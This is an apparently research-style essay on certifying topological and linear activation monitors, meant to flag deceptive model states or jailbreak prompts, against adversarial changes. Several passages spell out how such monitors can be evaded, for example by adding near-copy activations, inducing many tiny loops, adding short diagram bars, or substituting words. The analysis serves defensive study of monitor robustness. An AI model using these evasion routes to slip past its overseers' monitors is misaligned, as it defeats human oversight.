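Suppose a cloud has M points and none of them moves by more than ε. All M components appear at threshold 0, and M − 1 of them eventually merge into others. The thresholds at which they merge are the deaths, written in increasing order as d₁, d₂, and so on. By threshold dᵢ, the old cloud has at most M − i components left. The edges that joined them are at most 2ε longer in the new cloud, so by threshold dᵢ + 2ε the new cloud also has at most M − i components. Its i-th death is therefore at most dᵢ + 2ε. The same argument with the clouds swapped shows that the i-th death is at least dᵢ − 2ε. Every death therefore changes by at most 2ε, and so does their mean.

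The proof also covers the median, every percentile and the standard deviation, because none of these can change by more than the largest change to any death in the list. If a monitor flags clouds with a mean death above 7, and a cloud has a mean of 7.3, moving each activation by less than 0.15 cannot remove the flag. The sum of the deaths is less useful because, for 4,096 points, it can change by up to 8,190ε.

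The argument fails when points are added. If we place a fifth point 0.001 away from one corner of the unit square, the finite deaths change from 1, 1, 1 to roughly 0.001, 1, 1, 1, and the mean falls from 1 to about 0.75, even though the Hausdorff distance between the two clouds is only 0.001. An attacker who can add near-copies of existing activations can therefore bring the mean as close to zero as they like while the three long bars hardly change.

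For loops, the number of bars can change even when the number of points doesn't. For example, four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side, with all sides of length 1. At threshold 1, all five edges appear and both triangles fill in at once, so there is no loop. If the two ends of the shared side move apart by 0.001 each, that side grows to 1.002, while the four outer sides grow only to about 1.0005. Between those two thresholds, the outer sides form an unfilled loop.

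The same happens for any smaller movement, so an arbitrarily small change can raise the number of loops from 0 to 1. A cloud of 4,096 activations can contain 1,024 of these four-point shapes, placed far apart, and a single tiny movement of the cloud then creates 1,024 loops. The mean death of loops is unstable for the same reason. If a cloud has one loop that dies at 3, and a tiny movement creates another that dies at 1, the mean drops from 3 to 2.

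### The Stable Rank Network

In *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations*, Agerberg, Guidolin and colleagues (2025) built a classifier in which every step after the diagram has a known Lipschitz constant. Its vectorisation, the stable rank, gives the smallest number of bars a diagram could have after a change of size t. Under the bottleneck distance, such a change can delete every bar of length up to 2t but none longer, so the stable rank at t is the number of bars longer than 2t.

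A list of half the bar lengths, sorted from longest to shortest and padded with zeros, contains the same information. For the loops of the unit square, the list is 0.207, 0, 0, and so on. If no birth or death shifts by more than δ, no length changes by more than 2δ, so no entry in the sorted list changes by more than δ and the Lipschitz constant is 1. Extra short bars replace zeros further down the list with small numbers and leave the entries for the long bars unchanged, whereas they would lower a mean.

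The general version first passes all births and deaths through an increasing function, which the network can learn during training. If this function stretches distances at most K-fold, the Lipschitz constant becomes K. Agerberg and colleagues found that leaving the births and deaths unchanged worked about as well, and report results for that version, with K = 1. In that version the network receives only the lengths of the bars, so a loop that lasts from 1 to 1.4 gives the network the same input as one that lasts from 5 to 5.4.

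The sorted list then enters a neural network with five layers. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the products, which can stretch distances considerably. Each unit in this network instead compares its inputs x with stored values w and computes

max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

the largest difference between an input and its stored value, plus a constant. If no input changes by more than δ, the output doesn't either, and this remains true however many layers the designer stacks. After each layer the network subtracts the average of each feature. It omits the usual next step of dividing by the standard deviation, which could stretch distances again.

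The last layer produces one score per class. If the diagram changes by ε, each score changes by at most Kε. At worst the winning score falls by Kε while its nearest rival rises by Kε, so a margin of m shrinks by at most 2Kε. The decision therefore cannot change as long as

ε < m / (2K).

The paper prints this inequality in the wrong direction, but its results use the correct one. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Multiplying all the scores by ten would not enlarge the certificate, because K and the margin would both grow tenfold.

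### What the certificate achieved on ORBIT5K

Agerberg and colleagues tested the network on ORBIT5K, a standard benchmark of 5,000 point clouds. A simple formula generates each cloud's 1,000 points one after another in a unit square, beginning from a random point. The formula has a parameter r, which takes one of five values, and the classifier has to infer that value from the shape of the cloud. Some values leave large empty regions, so loops help identify r. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

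For comparison, they reimplemented PersLay, a neural network that learns its own vectorisation and has no limit on its Lipschitz constant. Both classifiers received only the loop diagrams. To attack PersLay, they used its gradients to search for a nearby diagram that it would misclassify. The search could move existing bars and add new ones close to the diagonal.

| Bottleneck radius | PersLay, accuracy under attack | Stable Rank Network, certified accuracy |
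|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.00001 | 27.4% | 79.6% |
| 0.01 | 27.4% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 24.8% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 51.3% |

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas PersLay's figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might have lowered them. The real gap is therefore at least as wide as the table suggests. But the certified model's ordinary accuracy was 4.8 percentage points below that of the reimplemented PersLay, and about 8 points below the 87.7% that PersLay's developers had reported for the original.

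The size of these radii can be judged against the distances between ORBIT5K diagrams. Two diagrams from the same class are on average between 0.9 and 5.0 apart, depending on the class. The closest two classes are 2.7 apart on average, and the most distant two are 19.4 apart. A radius of 0.00001, which was enough to ruin PersLay, is roughly a hundred-thousandth of the variation within a class. A radius of 1 is about the same as the variation within the tightest class.

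It is also not far from the most any certificate could achieve for the closest pair of classes. If two diagrams receive different decisions, their certified radii cannot add up to more than the distance between them, because otherwise some diagram would have to receive both decisions. For two diagrams 2.7 apart, the radii can average at most 1.35.

PersLay's accuracy under attack barely falls between a radius of 0.00001 and a radius of 1. This suggests that the attack succeeded mainly by adding very short bars, which add almost nothing to the bottleneck distance, and had little need to move the long ones. Agerberg and colleagues point to such bars as a likely reason for poor robustness. In describing the reimplementation, they mention no weighting that would make bars near the diagonal count for less. Adding one might remove the easiest attacks, but it wouldn't by itself provide a certificate.

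The attack also edits diagrams directly. An attacker who controls only the points may not be able to produce the diagram that fools PersLay, so the drop to 27.4% is evidence about only the last two steps of the pipeline. The certificate for the Stable Rank Network avoids this problem because it covers every diagram within the radius, whether or not moving the points could produce it.

The researchers multiplied all births and deaths by 1,000, so a radius of 1 in the table is 0.001 in the units of the square. They used the alpha complex, a smaller filtration with the same persistence diagrams as the Čech filtration, so the bottleneck distance between two diagrams is at most the Hausdorff distance between their point clouds. They describe the filtration's thresholds as ball radii, in which case a certified radius of 1 lets every point move by up to 0.001, while neighbouring points in a cloud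 of this size are typically about 0.03 apart.

An activation monitor would need a different filtration. The alpha complex is practical in the plane, but its number of simplices can grow exponentially with the dimension, and activations have thousands of dimensions. The Stable Rank Network would need no change, since it takes any persistence diagram as input, but its ORBIT5K accuracies are weak evidence of how well it would separate honest activations from deceptive ones.

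### What do landmark certificates certify?

Two papers from 2026 provide certificates for a different vectorisation, which compares bars with a grid of landmarks in the birth-death plane. Each landmark's entry in the vector is the sum of contributions from all bars close enough to it, with closer bars contributing more. Using several grids, from fine to coarse, captures differences at several scales.

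Majhi, Mitra and colleagues (2026) call their version PLACE in *A Closed-Form Persistence-Landmark Pipeline for Certified Point-Cloud and Graph Classification*. Its certificate applies to a nearest-centroid classifier, which computes the average vector of each class in the training data and assigns a new diagram to the class with the closest average. The certificate shows that the classifier trained on the available sample agrees with one that uses the averages of the whole population.

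The proof requires a radius r for which, with a chosen probability such as 95%, every training average lies within r of its population average. If r is less than half the smallest distance between two population averages, the certificate holds, and the two classifiers agree on every vector farther than 2r from the boundary between classes. Majhi and colleagues met this condition on 8 of 12 benchmarks, but not on the other four, which include ORBIT5K.

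This guarantee covers sampling error and does not protect against evasion. An attacker who pushes a diagram well across the boundary changes the decision of both classifiers, so they still agree. Agreement also does not imply accuracy. On DHFR, a molecule benchmark where the condition held, the nearest-centroid classifier was right only about 59.5% of the time. The paper includes another theorem about correct classification, but it requires all members of a class to lie close to their average, which Majhi and colleagues note cannot be verified from training data alone.

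The same vectorisation can nevertheless support a certificate against evasion. Bagchi, Majhi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Persistence Diagrams via Landmark Embeddings*, give one for any fixed linear rule that compares a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold. No change in the diagram smaller than

|score − threshold| / (n · L · length of the weight vector)

can alter the decision. Here n is the largest number of bars a diagram may have, and L is the most by which the contribution of a single bar can change per unit of movement. They also derive a radius for the nearest-centroid classifier, which first subtracts the uncertainty about the averages from the margin and then divides by 2nL. Both formulas concern changes to the diagram, as the Stable Rank Network's does, but the paper doesn't test them on a classification benchmark.

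The factor n appears because the vectorisation sums a contribution from each bar, and all n bars can shift at once even when the bottleneck distance is small. PLACE has L = 1, and its experiments keep the 50 longest bars of each diagram. With a weight vector of norm 1 and a score 0.8 above the threshold, the certified bottleneck radius is 0.8/50, or 0.016. If the monitor kept all 4,095 finite component bars of a cloud of 4,096 activations, the radius would be about 0.0002.

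Keeping only the longest bars can make the landmark entries jump. Suppose the 50th and 51st bars are almost equally long, but one appears near threshold 1 and the other near threshold 5. If only 50 bars are kept, a tiny movement can change which of the two is included, and the landmark entries change abruptly. Bagchi and colleagues warn that such selection can be discontinuous near ties and needs separate control. Their certificate therefore starts from the shortened diagram, so the stability theorem, which applies to the full diagram, does not cover the selection step. The Stable Rank Network avoids this problem because its sorted list of bar lengths hardly changes when two bars of nearly equal length swap places.

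A stability bound does not guarantee that clearly different diagrams receive different vectors, and most vectorisations come with no proof that they do. For the landmark approach, Majhi and colleagues prove that they do when a pair of diagrams meets a condition ruling out cancellation, where one bar moves towards a landmark while another moves away from it. In their checks on four chemical benchmarks, at least 99.7% of the relevant pairs met the condition. However, they also cite a theorem that no vectorisation into Euclidean space, even with infinitely many coordinates, preserves all bottleneck distances to within constant factors.

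### From a margin to a movement of activations

Suppose a designer trains a Stable Rank Network with K = 1 on Vietoris-Rips diagrams of activations. For one cloud, it gives "deceptive" a score of 2.1 and "honest" a score of 1.3. The margin is 0.8, so the certified bottleneck radius is 0.8/2, or 0.4. As long as the diagram changes by less than 0.4, the "deceptive" score stays above 1.7 and the "honest" score stays below it.

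The diagram changes by at most twice the largest movement of any activation. The monitor therefore keeps its flag if every activation moves by less than 0.2. The Hausdorff version of the theorem extends this guarantee to added activations, if each is less than 0.2 from an existing one.

If the cloud contains one activation from each prompt in a batch, an attacker who controls a single prompt can move only one point. Each affected distance then has only one moving endpoint, so it changes by at most the distance that point moves, and the certificate covers any movement of less than 0.4.

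A persistence image would give a far smaller radius from the same margin. Suppose its classifier has a constant of 1 with respect to the order-1 Wasserstein distance, so that the diagram may again change by 0.4, but in total over all bars. For loops in a cloud of 4,096 activations, under the bound from the previous section, the diagram can change by up to about 8.4 million times the total movement of the points, so the certificate would cover a combined movement of about 0.00000005 across the whole cloud. Margins from different classifiers are not directly comparable, since each has its own scale, and a persistence image might separate the classes more widely. But its margin would have to be millions of times larger to make up the difference.

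## Does topology certify more than an ordinary probe does?

In the last example, a topological monitor provably kept its flag as long as every activation moved by less than 0.2. An ordinary linear probe has the same kind of certificate, which is exact and takes one division to compute.

### The linear probe's radius

A linear probe's Lipschitz constant is ‖w‖, the length of its weight vector, and a movement straight towards the boundary changes the score by the full amount that this constant allows. If the probe raises a flag when its score s = w·h + b is above zero, with the threshold absorbed into b, its certified radius is therefore

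|w·h + b| / ‖w‖,

and no method can prove a larger one. For example, take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20 and w has length 5, so the radius is 4. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), which is 4 away from h. The topological certificate for the unit square was looser, covering only about half the movement that removed the flag.

The formula extends to monitors that combine many tokens. If the monitor takes the highest score in the prompt, the prompt stays flagged as long as the highest-scoring activation moves by less than its own radius. Adding activations can't remove the flag if the existing ones don't move, no matter how far the new ones are from them. The topological certificate covers added activations only if they are close to existing ones.

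Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, presents a classifier for harmful prompts and compares it with a probe that has this kind of certificate. The probe is a logistic regression, which is linear, on the prompt's averaged embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Thapliyal nonetheless describes the classifier's advantage as "the formal certification that no probe-based approach provides". Thapliyal measures an attack by the largest change to any single number in a vector. Under that measure, the formula divides by the sum of the absolute weights instead of the length of w, which gives 20/7, or about 2.9, in the example above.

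Thapliyal proves a certificate for a classifier that reads the embeddings one at a time. At each step, the classifier multiplies a hidden state by a matrix and adds a contribution from the next embedding. In one trained version, the matrix could enlarge a disturbance by a factor of up to 1.091 per step, or about 260-fold over 64 tokens. A version trained to keep the factor below 1 avoided this growth. Because every step is linear, the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in all the embeddings, so the linear probe's formula applies here too.

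At a radius of 0.0001, the proof covered 59% of the comments that the constrained version classified correctly, against 41% for the unconstrained one. Dropping one letter from a word changes its embedding by well over that radius on average. Thapliyal also built a larger, non-linear version, to which the proof doesn't apply. That version ranked harmful prompts less accurately than the logistic regression on all three benchmarks, and word substitutions evaded it on 28 of 30 direct requests.

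### Probes with more than one layer

A probe that contains a small neural network has no one-line formula for its certificate, but its designer can limit how much each layer stretches distances. If no layer's weight matrix lengthens any vector, and the functions between layers don't stretch distances either, the whole probe has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes one run of the probe, as it does for the Stable Rank Network.

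A loose Lipschitz constant shrinks the certificate. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the sigmoid function, which turns a score into a probability, has a constant of 1/4, where earlier work had reported 1. Suppose a linear probe with a weight vector of length 1 gives a probability of 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Dividing the margin of 0.4 by the constant gives a certified radius of 0.4 with the old constant and 1.6 with the new one. The exact radius is about 2.2.

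Underestimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector is worse than using a loose bound, because it produces a false certificate. Brau and colleagues warn that a common way of computing this quantity approaches the true value from below, so stopping early inflates the certified radius. They also describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable flaws in a published certifier. In one demonstration, it certified 98.42% of a set of test images at a radius within which the researchers found adversarial examples.

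The other drawback is that a constrained network's certificates are tiny unless its training also favors wide margins, which takes data. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

Formal verification analyses the finished network without changing the probe's training. A verifier computes bounds on every neuron's output over all allowed inputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and computes new bounds for each. For the common networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, so the number of cases can grow exponentially.

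Teams test these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11. The 2026 benchmarks include fully connected image classifiers with up to 3,072 inputs and 1.1 million parameters. A probe with one hidden layer of 256 units, reading an activation of 4,096 numbers, has about 1.05 million weights, so verifying the probe by itself is a problem of similar size to these benchmarks.

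Verification can currently give a radius for activations but not for text, because a radius for text would require verifying the language model together with its probe, and language models are too large for that. In the competition's image classification tasks, the models most similar to a language model are vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The competition's sentence classifier has 4,000 parameters and takes 30 numbers as input. A model with 7 billion parameters is about 90,000 times as large as the bigger vision transformer.

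### Certificates from added noise

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, treats the classifier as a black box. With two classes and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, if the winning class receives a share p of the votes, the certified radius is

σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

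This procedure doesn't increase the radius that can be certified for a linear probe. The noise shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so if an activation is flagged with score s, a share p = Φ(s / (σ‖w‖)) of its noisy copies are flagged too. Putting this p into the formula gives s/‖w‖, the radius the probe already had. Estimating p by sampling lowers the certified radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the designer can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the certified radius to about 2.46σ even when the true radius is far larger.

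Smoothing is more useful for non-linear monitors, and it takes little compute if the designer adds the noise to the activation, because only the probe has to be rerun. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) does this for image models by adding noise to vectors in a latent space instead of to pixels.

Attackers change text, however, and smoothing can be applied to text too. *CluCERT* (2025) and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) both certify robustness up to some number of changed words or tokens. The second method keeps k randomly chosen tokens from among the N that carry the prompt's meaning, classifies what remains, and repeats. If an attacker has replaced 3 of 100 such tokens, a sample of 10 excludes all three about 73% of the time, and a sample of 50 only 12% of the time. Smaller samples therefore allow a larger certificate but give the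 classifier less information. If k equals N, every sample contains all the attacker's changes and the method certifies nothing.

For an activation monitor, each of these samples requires another run of the language model, which removes the main advantage of a probe. *RRISE* (2026) reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the vote in a single pass, then subtracting a safety allowance calibrated on held-out data. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic and relies on new inputs resembling the held-out data, but an attacker has no reason to choose such inputs.

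### Monitors that record ranges of neurons

Some monitors derive their guarantees from the activations themselves. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes a monitor that records which patterns of neuron activity occur on the training data and warns when a new input produces an unfamiliar one. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) adds provable bounds on the values each neuron could take if a training input changed by up to Δ. A simple version of this monitor stores each neuron's lowest and highest bounds across all training inputs and warns when any neuron's value falls outside its stored range.

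The proof guarantees that an input within Δ of a training example never causes a warning. Cheng wanted this guarantee because a self-driving system had been raising false alarms over tiny changes in lighting. In a laboratory test on a race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected unfamiliar conditions such as darkness or ice about as often as before.

Security against evasion needs the opposite guarantee, that small changes to a harmful input can't stop the monitor from flagging it. Cheng's bounds widen the region in which the monitor raises no flag, which gives slightly more room to an attacker who keeps every neuron within its range. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from neuron activations, monitors whether a model's behaviour is likely to be correct. It has been applied to a vision transformer with 263,168 activation values per input, but its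 learned rules don't provide a certified radius around a flagged input either.

### Why robust detection is hard

Past results suggest that detecting manipulated inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and concluded that the properties thought to distinguish adversarial inputs were not intrinsic to them. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

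In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust around a clean input x up to distance ε if it classifies x correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies everything else within ε. The new classifier receives an input y that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, and works as follows:

1. Run the detector on y. If it accepts y, use its label.
2. If it rejects y, search all inputs within ε/2 of y for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

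The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of y and the detector accepts x. Any accepted input the search finds lies within ε/2 of y, and therefore within ε of x, where every accepted input has the correct label. So the new classifier is correct everywhere within ε/2 of x.

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the number of replaced tokens in a prompt. A detector that withstands six replacements would therefore yield a classifier that withstands three. This classifier would be too slow to use, since a 500-token prompt has about 2 × 10²² variants with three replaced tokens, assuming a 100,000-token vocabulary. But nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust by spending more computation at decision time, so Tramèr argues that we should be suspicious of a detector that implies a far more robust classifier, even a slow one.

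He applied this test to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. For example, one detector's claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% at a radius of 2.9, while the best classifier's was 30% at half that radius. Most of these detectors had been tested only against attacks that didn't adapt to them.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the detector works, so it also covers detectors that read persistence diagrams. A monitor that labels transcripts as deceptive or honest is already a classifier, so the reduction adds nothing there. Tramèr considers the argument weaker for certified detectors. With unlimited computation, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every nearby input, so a slow classifier with a large certificate would be less surprising. The published results still fit the pattern. The best certified classifier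 he considered reached 39% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at twice that change, 8/255. A claim of computationally efficient certified detection at several times the radius of certified classifiers would break that pattern, so it would need an explanation of where the extra robustness comes from.

### What topology adds

Persistence diagrams can record relations among activations that an averaged score misses. Suppose four activations lie at the corners of a square in one case and are evenly spaced along a line in another, with the same centre in both. A probe that averages its scores gives both sets the same result, whatever its weights, but only the square's diagram contains a loop.

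Diagrams also don't depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating every activation by 90 degrees about the origin preserves all distances, so the diagram stays the same. The same rotation moves the activation in the first example from (3, 4) to (−4, 3), which lowers the probe's score from 20 to −5 and removes the flag. This advantage would matter for comparing models that represent the same information in different coordinates. It doesn't help against an input adversary, who can't rotate a fixed model's activations at will.

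A sorted list of all the distances between pairs of activations also has these properties and a stability guarantee. Each entry changes by at most twice the largest movement of any activation, the same constant as in the bottleneck theorem. Like persistence, the list does not depend on the choice of coordinates and distinguishes the square from the line, but computing it requires no filtration. The case for persistence over this list therefore depends on whether loops and components separate harmful from harmless inputs better than plain distances do.

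### How large are harmless disturbances?

Stability might still be useful when nobody is attacking. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on details such as how many requests a graphics processor handles at once (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how this affects probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The study used 768 probes, trained to recognise spam or the sentiment of film reviews from activations at four depths and four token positions. Khatri trained each probe on activations computed at one numerical precision in batches of four, then tested it at other precisions and batch sizes.

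With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size typically moved an activation by about 1% of its length. For probes that read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of verdicts changed across all comparisons, and accuracy never moved by more than 0.47 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

Ordinary probes therefore already withstand this noise, largely because rounding errors aren't directed toward the decision boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, a random movement of length r typically has a component of only about r/64 along the probe's weight vector. Khatri found that real rounding noise is less evenly spread. It tends to be larger in directions where the activations vary more, but it showed no systematic drift.

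The stability theorem offers some reassurance at this scale too, since every bar longer than 4% of a typical activation's length survives if no activation moves by more than 1% of that length. But 1% is Khatri's median, and the theorem's guarantee depends on the largest movement in the cloud. He also found that the noise changes which activations are close neighbours, with the sets of ten nearest neighbours overlapping by about 95% under bfloat16. He warns that monitors based on local structure are more exposed than his probes. Bar lengths can survive these changes, though counts of short bars may be affected. His probes also had easy tasks, and he expects safety probes, which often have smaller margins, to be more sensitive.

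Rounding affects probes more once the model starts generating text, because it can change which tokens the model chooses. Under bfloat16, changing the batch size changed the first token for 2.1% of inputs, and by the twentieth token the texts had diverged in 25% of the pairs of runs. At that position, probe verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the texts had diverged, against 0.15% where they matched. When two runs process different tokens, the difference between their activations in an early layer is about as large as the activations themselves, and about 300 times the rounding noise in that layer.

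## How large a change to the text would a certificate cover?

The earlier topological certificate holds as long as every activation moves by less than 0.2. But an attacker changes words, which the model then turns into new activations. If the model had a Lipschitz constant L from its input to the monitored layer, the certificate would cover any input change smaller than 0.2/L. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, have no such constant unless the size of their inputs is limited. For models that predict text well, the bounds researchers have proved on L are astronomically large.

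### Why attention can stretch distances without limit

Self-attention moves information between the tokens in a transformer. For each token, the layer computes a score for every token it can attend to by multiplying the two tokens' vectors through a learned matrix. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' vectors, multiplied by another learned matrix. Each score is a product of two input vectors and a learned matrix, so doubling every vector quadruples the scores.

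Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no global Lipschitz constant. To illustrate their argument, suppose three tokens have the single-number values 0, 10 and −10, and a score is the product of two values. The first token's scores are all 0, so it weights the three tokens equally and its output is 0. If its value rises to 0.1, its scores for the other two become 1 and −1, most of the weight shifts to the token at 10, and the output rises to about 5.8, moving 58 times as far as the input. With the outer tokens at 100 and −100, raising the first token by only 0.01 moves its output by about 58, or roughly 5,750 times as far. This ratio grows with the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

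Limiting the length of the vectors restores a constant. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, consider this a minor restriction, because a real model has only finitely many possible inputs. Most transformers also rescale each vector before attention, a step called normalisation, so that its length can't exceed a limit set by the model's parameters. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if n tokens have vectors no longer than R, the Lipschitz constant of one attention unit is at most

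√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

Here A is the matrix that produces the scores, V is the matrix that multiplies the average, and ‖·‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. This version is for models that generate text, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If both matrices have a norm of 1, R is 20 and n is 100, the bound is about 7,000. Doubling R roughly quadruples it, and making the text four times as long roughly doubles it.

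Brau and colleagues point out that normalisation stretches distances without limit when the numbers in a vector are nearly equal, because it divides by their spread. Adding a small constant to the denominator keeps the stretch finite, but it can still be large.

Attention usually stretches distances less on ordinary text than the worst case suggests. Castin and colleagues measured the stretch around particular inputs in two language models, BERT and GPT-2, using passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. It mostly grew like n^(1/4), where n is the text length, so a text 16 times as long had about twice the stretch. For vectors constructed to be difficult, it grew like √n, so the same increase in length quadrupled it. In the trained GPT-2, however, growth could exceed √n even on real text, apparently because longer inputs also had vectors of greater magnitude after normalisation.

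Neither measurement shows what an attacker can do. The stretch at one input applies only to nearby inputs, while a certificate needs a limit that holds everywhere the attacker can reach. The other measurement used difficult vectors that the researchers wrote directly into the attention layer, and perhaps no text produces them.

Sharper bounds account for how a token spreads its attention. Luo and colleagues describe one by Yudin and colleagues in which the term that grows with vector length disappears when each token puts all its weight on a single other token. Kim and colleagues instead change the architecture, replacing the product in the attention score with a negative squared distance. This gives a global constant, but their bound still grows with the length of the text, and an existing model would need retraining to use the new score.

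### From one layer to a whole model

Each layer of a standard transformer adds the output of its attention step to that step's input, then adds the output of a small neural network to that network's input. If the added part has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2. Mistral 7B's 32 layers contain 64 such additions, so multiplying the bounds would give 2^64, or about 2 × 10^19, even if every added part had a constant of only 1.

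In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) tried to design transformers that keep this product small. They replaced the additions with weighted averages, scaled down the attention scores and removed normalisation. After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They tested how often their largest models, which had 145 million parameters, correctly predicted the next token of internet text.

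| Proven Lipschitz bound | Validation accuracy | 0.2 divided by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 0.02 |
| 10^110 | 36.5% | 2 × 10^−111 |
| 10^264 | 39.5% | 2 × 10^−265 |
| None (ordinary training) | 39.4% | No certificate |

The last column assumes, for illustration only, that the monitor and the bound measure distance in the same way. The 0.2 comes from an invented margin, and no one has trained a topological monitor on these models. But no realistic margin would make up for a factor of 10^264. Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text.

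Models with small bounds can perform well on easier tasks. A much smaller transformer, trained only on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. But the bound grows rapidly with depth if the weight matrices can stretch vectors at all, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy on internet text without letting them do so.

The bound of 10^264 is almost certainly far above the true constant. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation value in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so the model operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes at every layer. But small activations don't prove that the true constant is small. A function whose values stay between −160 and 160 can still be very steep in places, and a batch of ordinary text is unlikely to include the inputs an attacker would look for.

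Brau and colleagues know of no one who has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those achieved for convolutional networks, an older design for processing images. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

### Tighter bounds for a single attention head

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) obtains much tighter bounds for a single attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. The smallest GPT-2 model has 144 heads. The paper bounds how far a head's output can move along a chosen direction, such as the weight vector of a linear probe. Because a layer adds up its heads' outputs, this bound also limits how much the head can directly change the probe's score.

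When the attacker may choose from a list of substitutes for each token, a program can find the exact worst case. Suppose first that the token doing the attending is fixed. The choice at position j then determines a positive number wⱼ, from which the softmax computes the weight, and a value vⱼ along the probe's direction. The head's output in that direction is

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

This weighted average exceeds a target T exactly when w₁(v₁ − T) + w₂(v₂ − T) + … is greater than zero. Each term depends on only one position, so the program can separately pick the token that makes each term largest. It then searches for the highest T that the attacker can reach. With 100 positions and ten choices at each, it evaluates 1,000 terms for every T it tries, instead of 10^100 combinations. If the attending token can change too, the program repeats the search for each of its substitutes.

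Finding the exact worst case is much harder when vectors can move continuously. It is NP-hard even for two tokens if the attending token also varies and each number in a vector has its own range. Ataei therefore computes an upper bound whose error shrinks with the square of the allowed movement. If the vectors may move a tenth as far, the output moves about a tenth as far, but the error falls to about a hundredth. On every head of GPT-2, the bound was tighter than those from a standard verification method, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

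These results do not yet extend from the text to a monitor deep in the model. Each vector entering the first layer depends on a single token and its position, so a list of substitutes for each token describes the attacker's options exactly. In later layers, each vector depends on many tokens, so separate lists no longer describe those options. Ataei's experiments vary the vectors that each head reads, not the words of a prompt.

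### Text changes in jumps

Even if a transformer had a Lipschitz constant of 1, a certificate might not cover the replacement of a single token, because text cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. Replacing a token swaps one embedding for another, and the distances between a model's embeddings are fixed. If the certified radius is smaller than the shortest of these distances, the certificate covers no substitution.

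Newhouse and colleagues cap the root-mean-square length of their embeddings (the ordinary length divided by the square root of the number of entries) at 1. Two perpendicular embeddings of that length are about 1.41 apart, which is about 70 times the radius of 0.02 in the table. The bound of 10 includes a factor of 8 that applies only to the model's final scores, so the bound for a hidden layer would be closer to 1. But even with a bound of 1, the radius would be 0.2, and the certificate would cover only substitutions whose embeddings are very similar to the originals.

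A better classifier could have a larger certified radius, but the geometry of the cloud limits how large. Suppose every activation has norm at most ℓ. Two activations are then at most 2ℓ apart, so no finite bar in a Vietoris-Rips diagram is longer than 2ℓ. Pairing every finite bar with the diagonal shows that any two such diagrams are within a bottleneck distance of ℓ. If the monitor leaves at least one possible cloud unflagged, no flagged cloud can have a certified bottleneck radius above ℓ. The stability theorem allows the diagram to change by as much as D when one activation moves by D, so a certificate based on it cannot cover a movement larger than ℓ.

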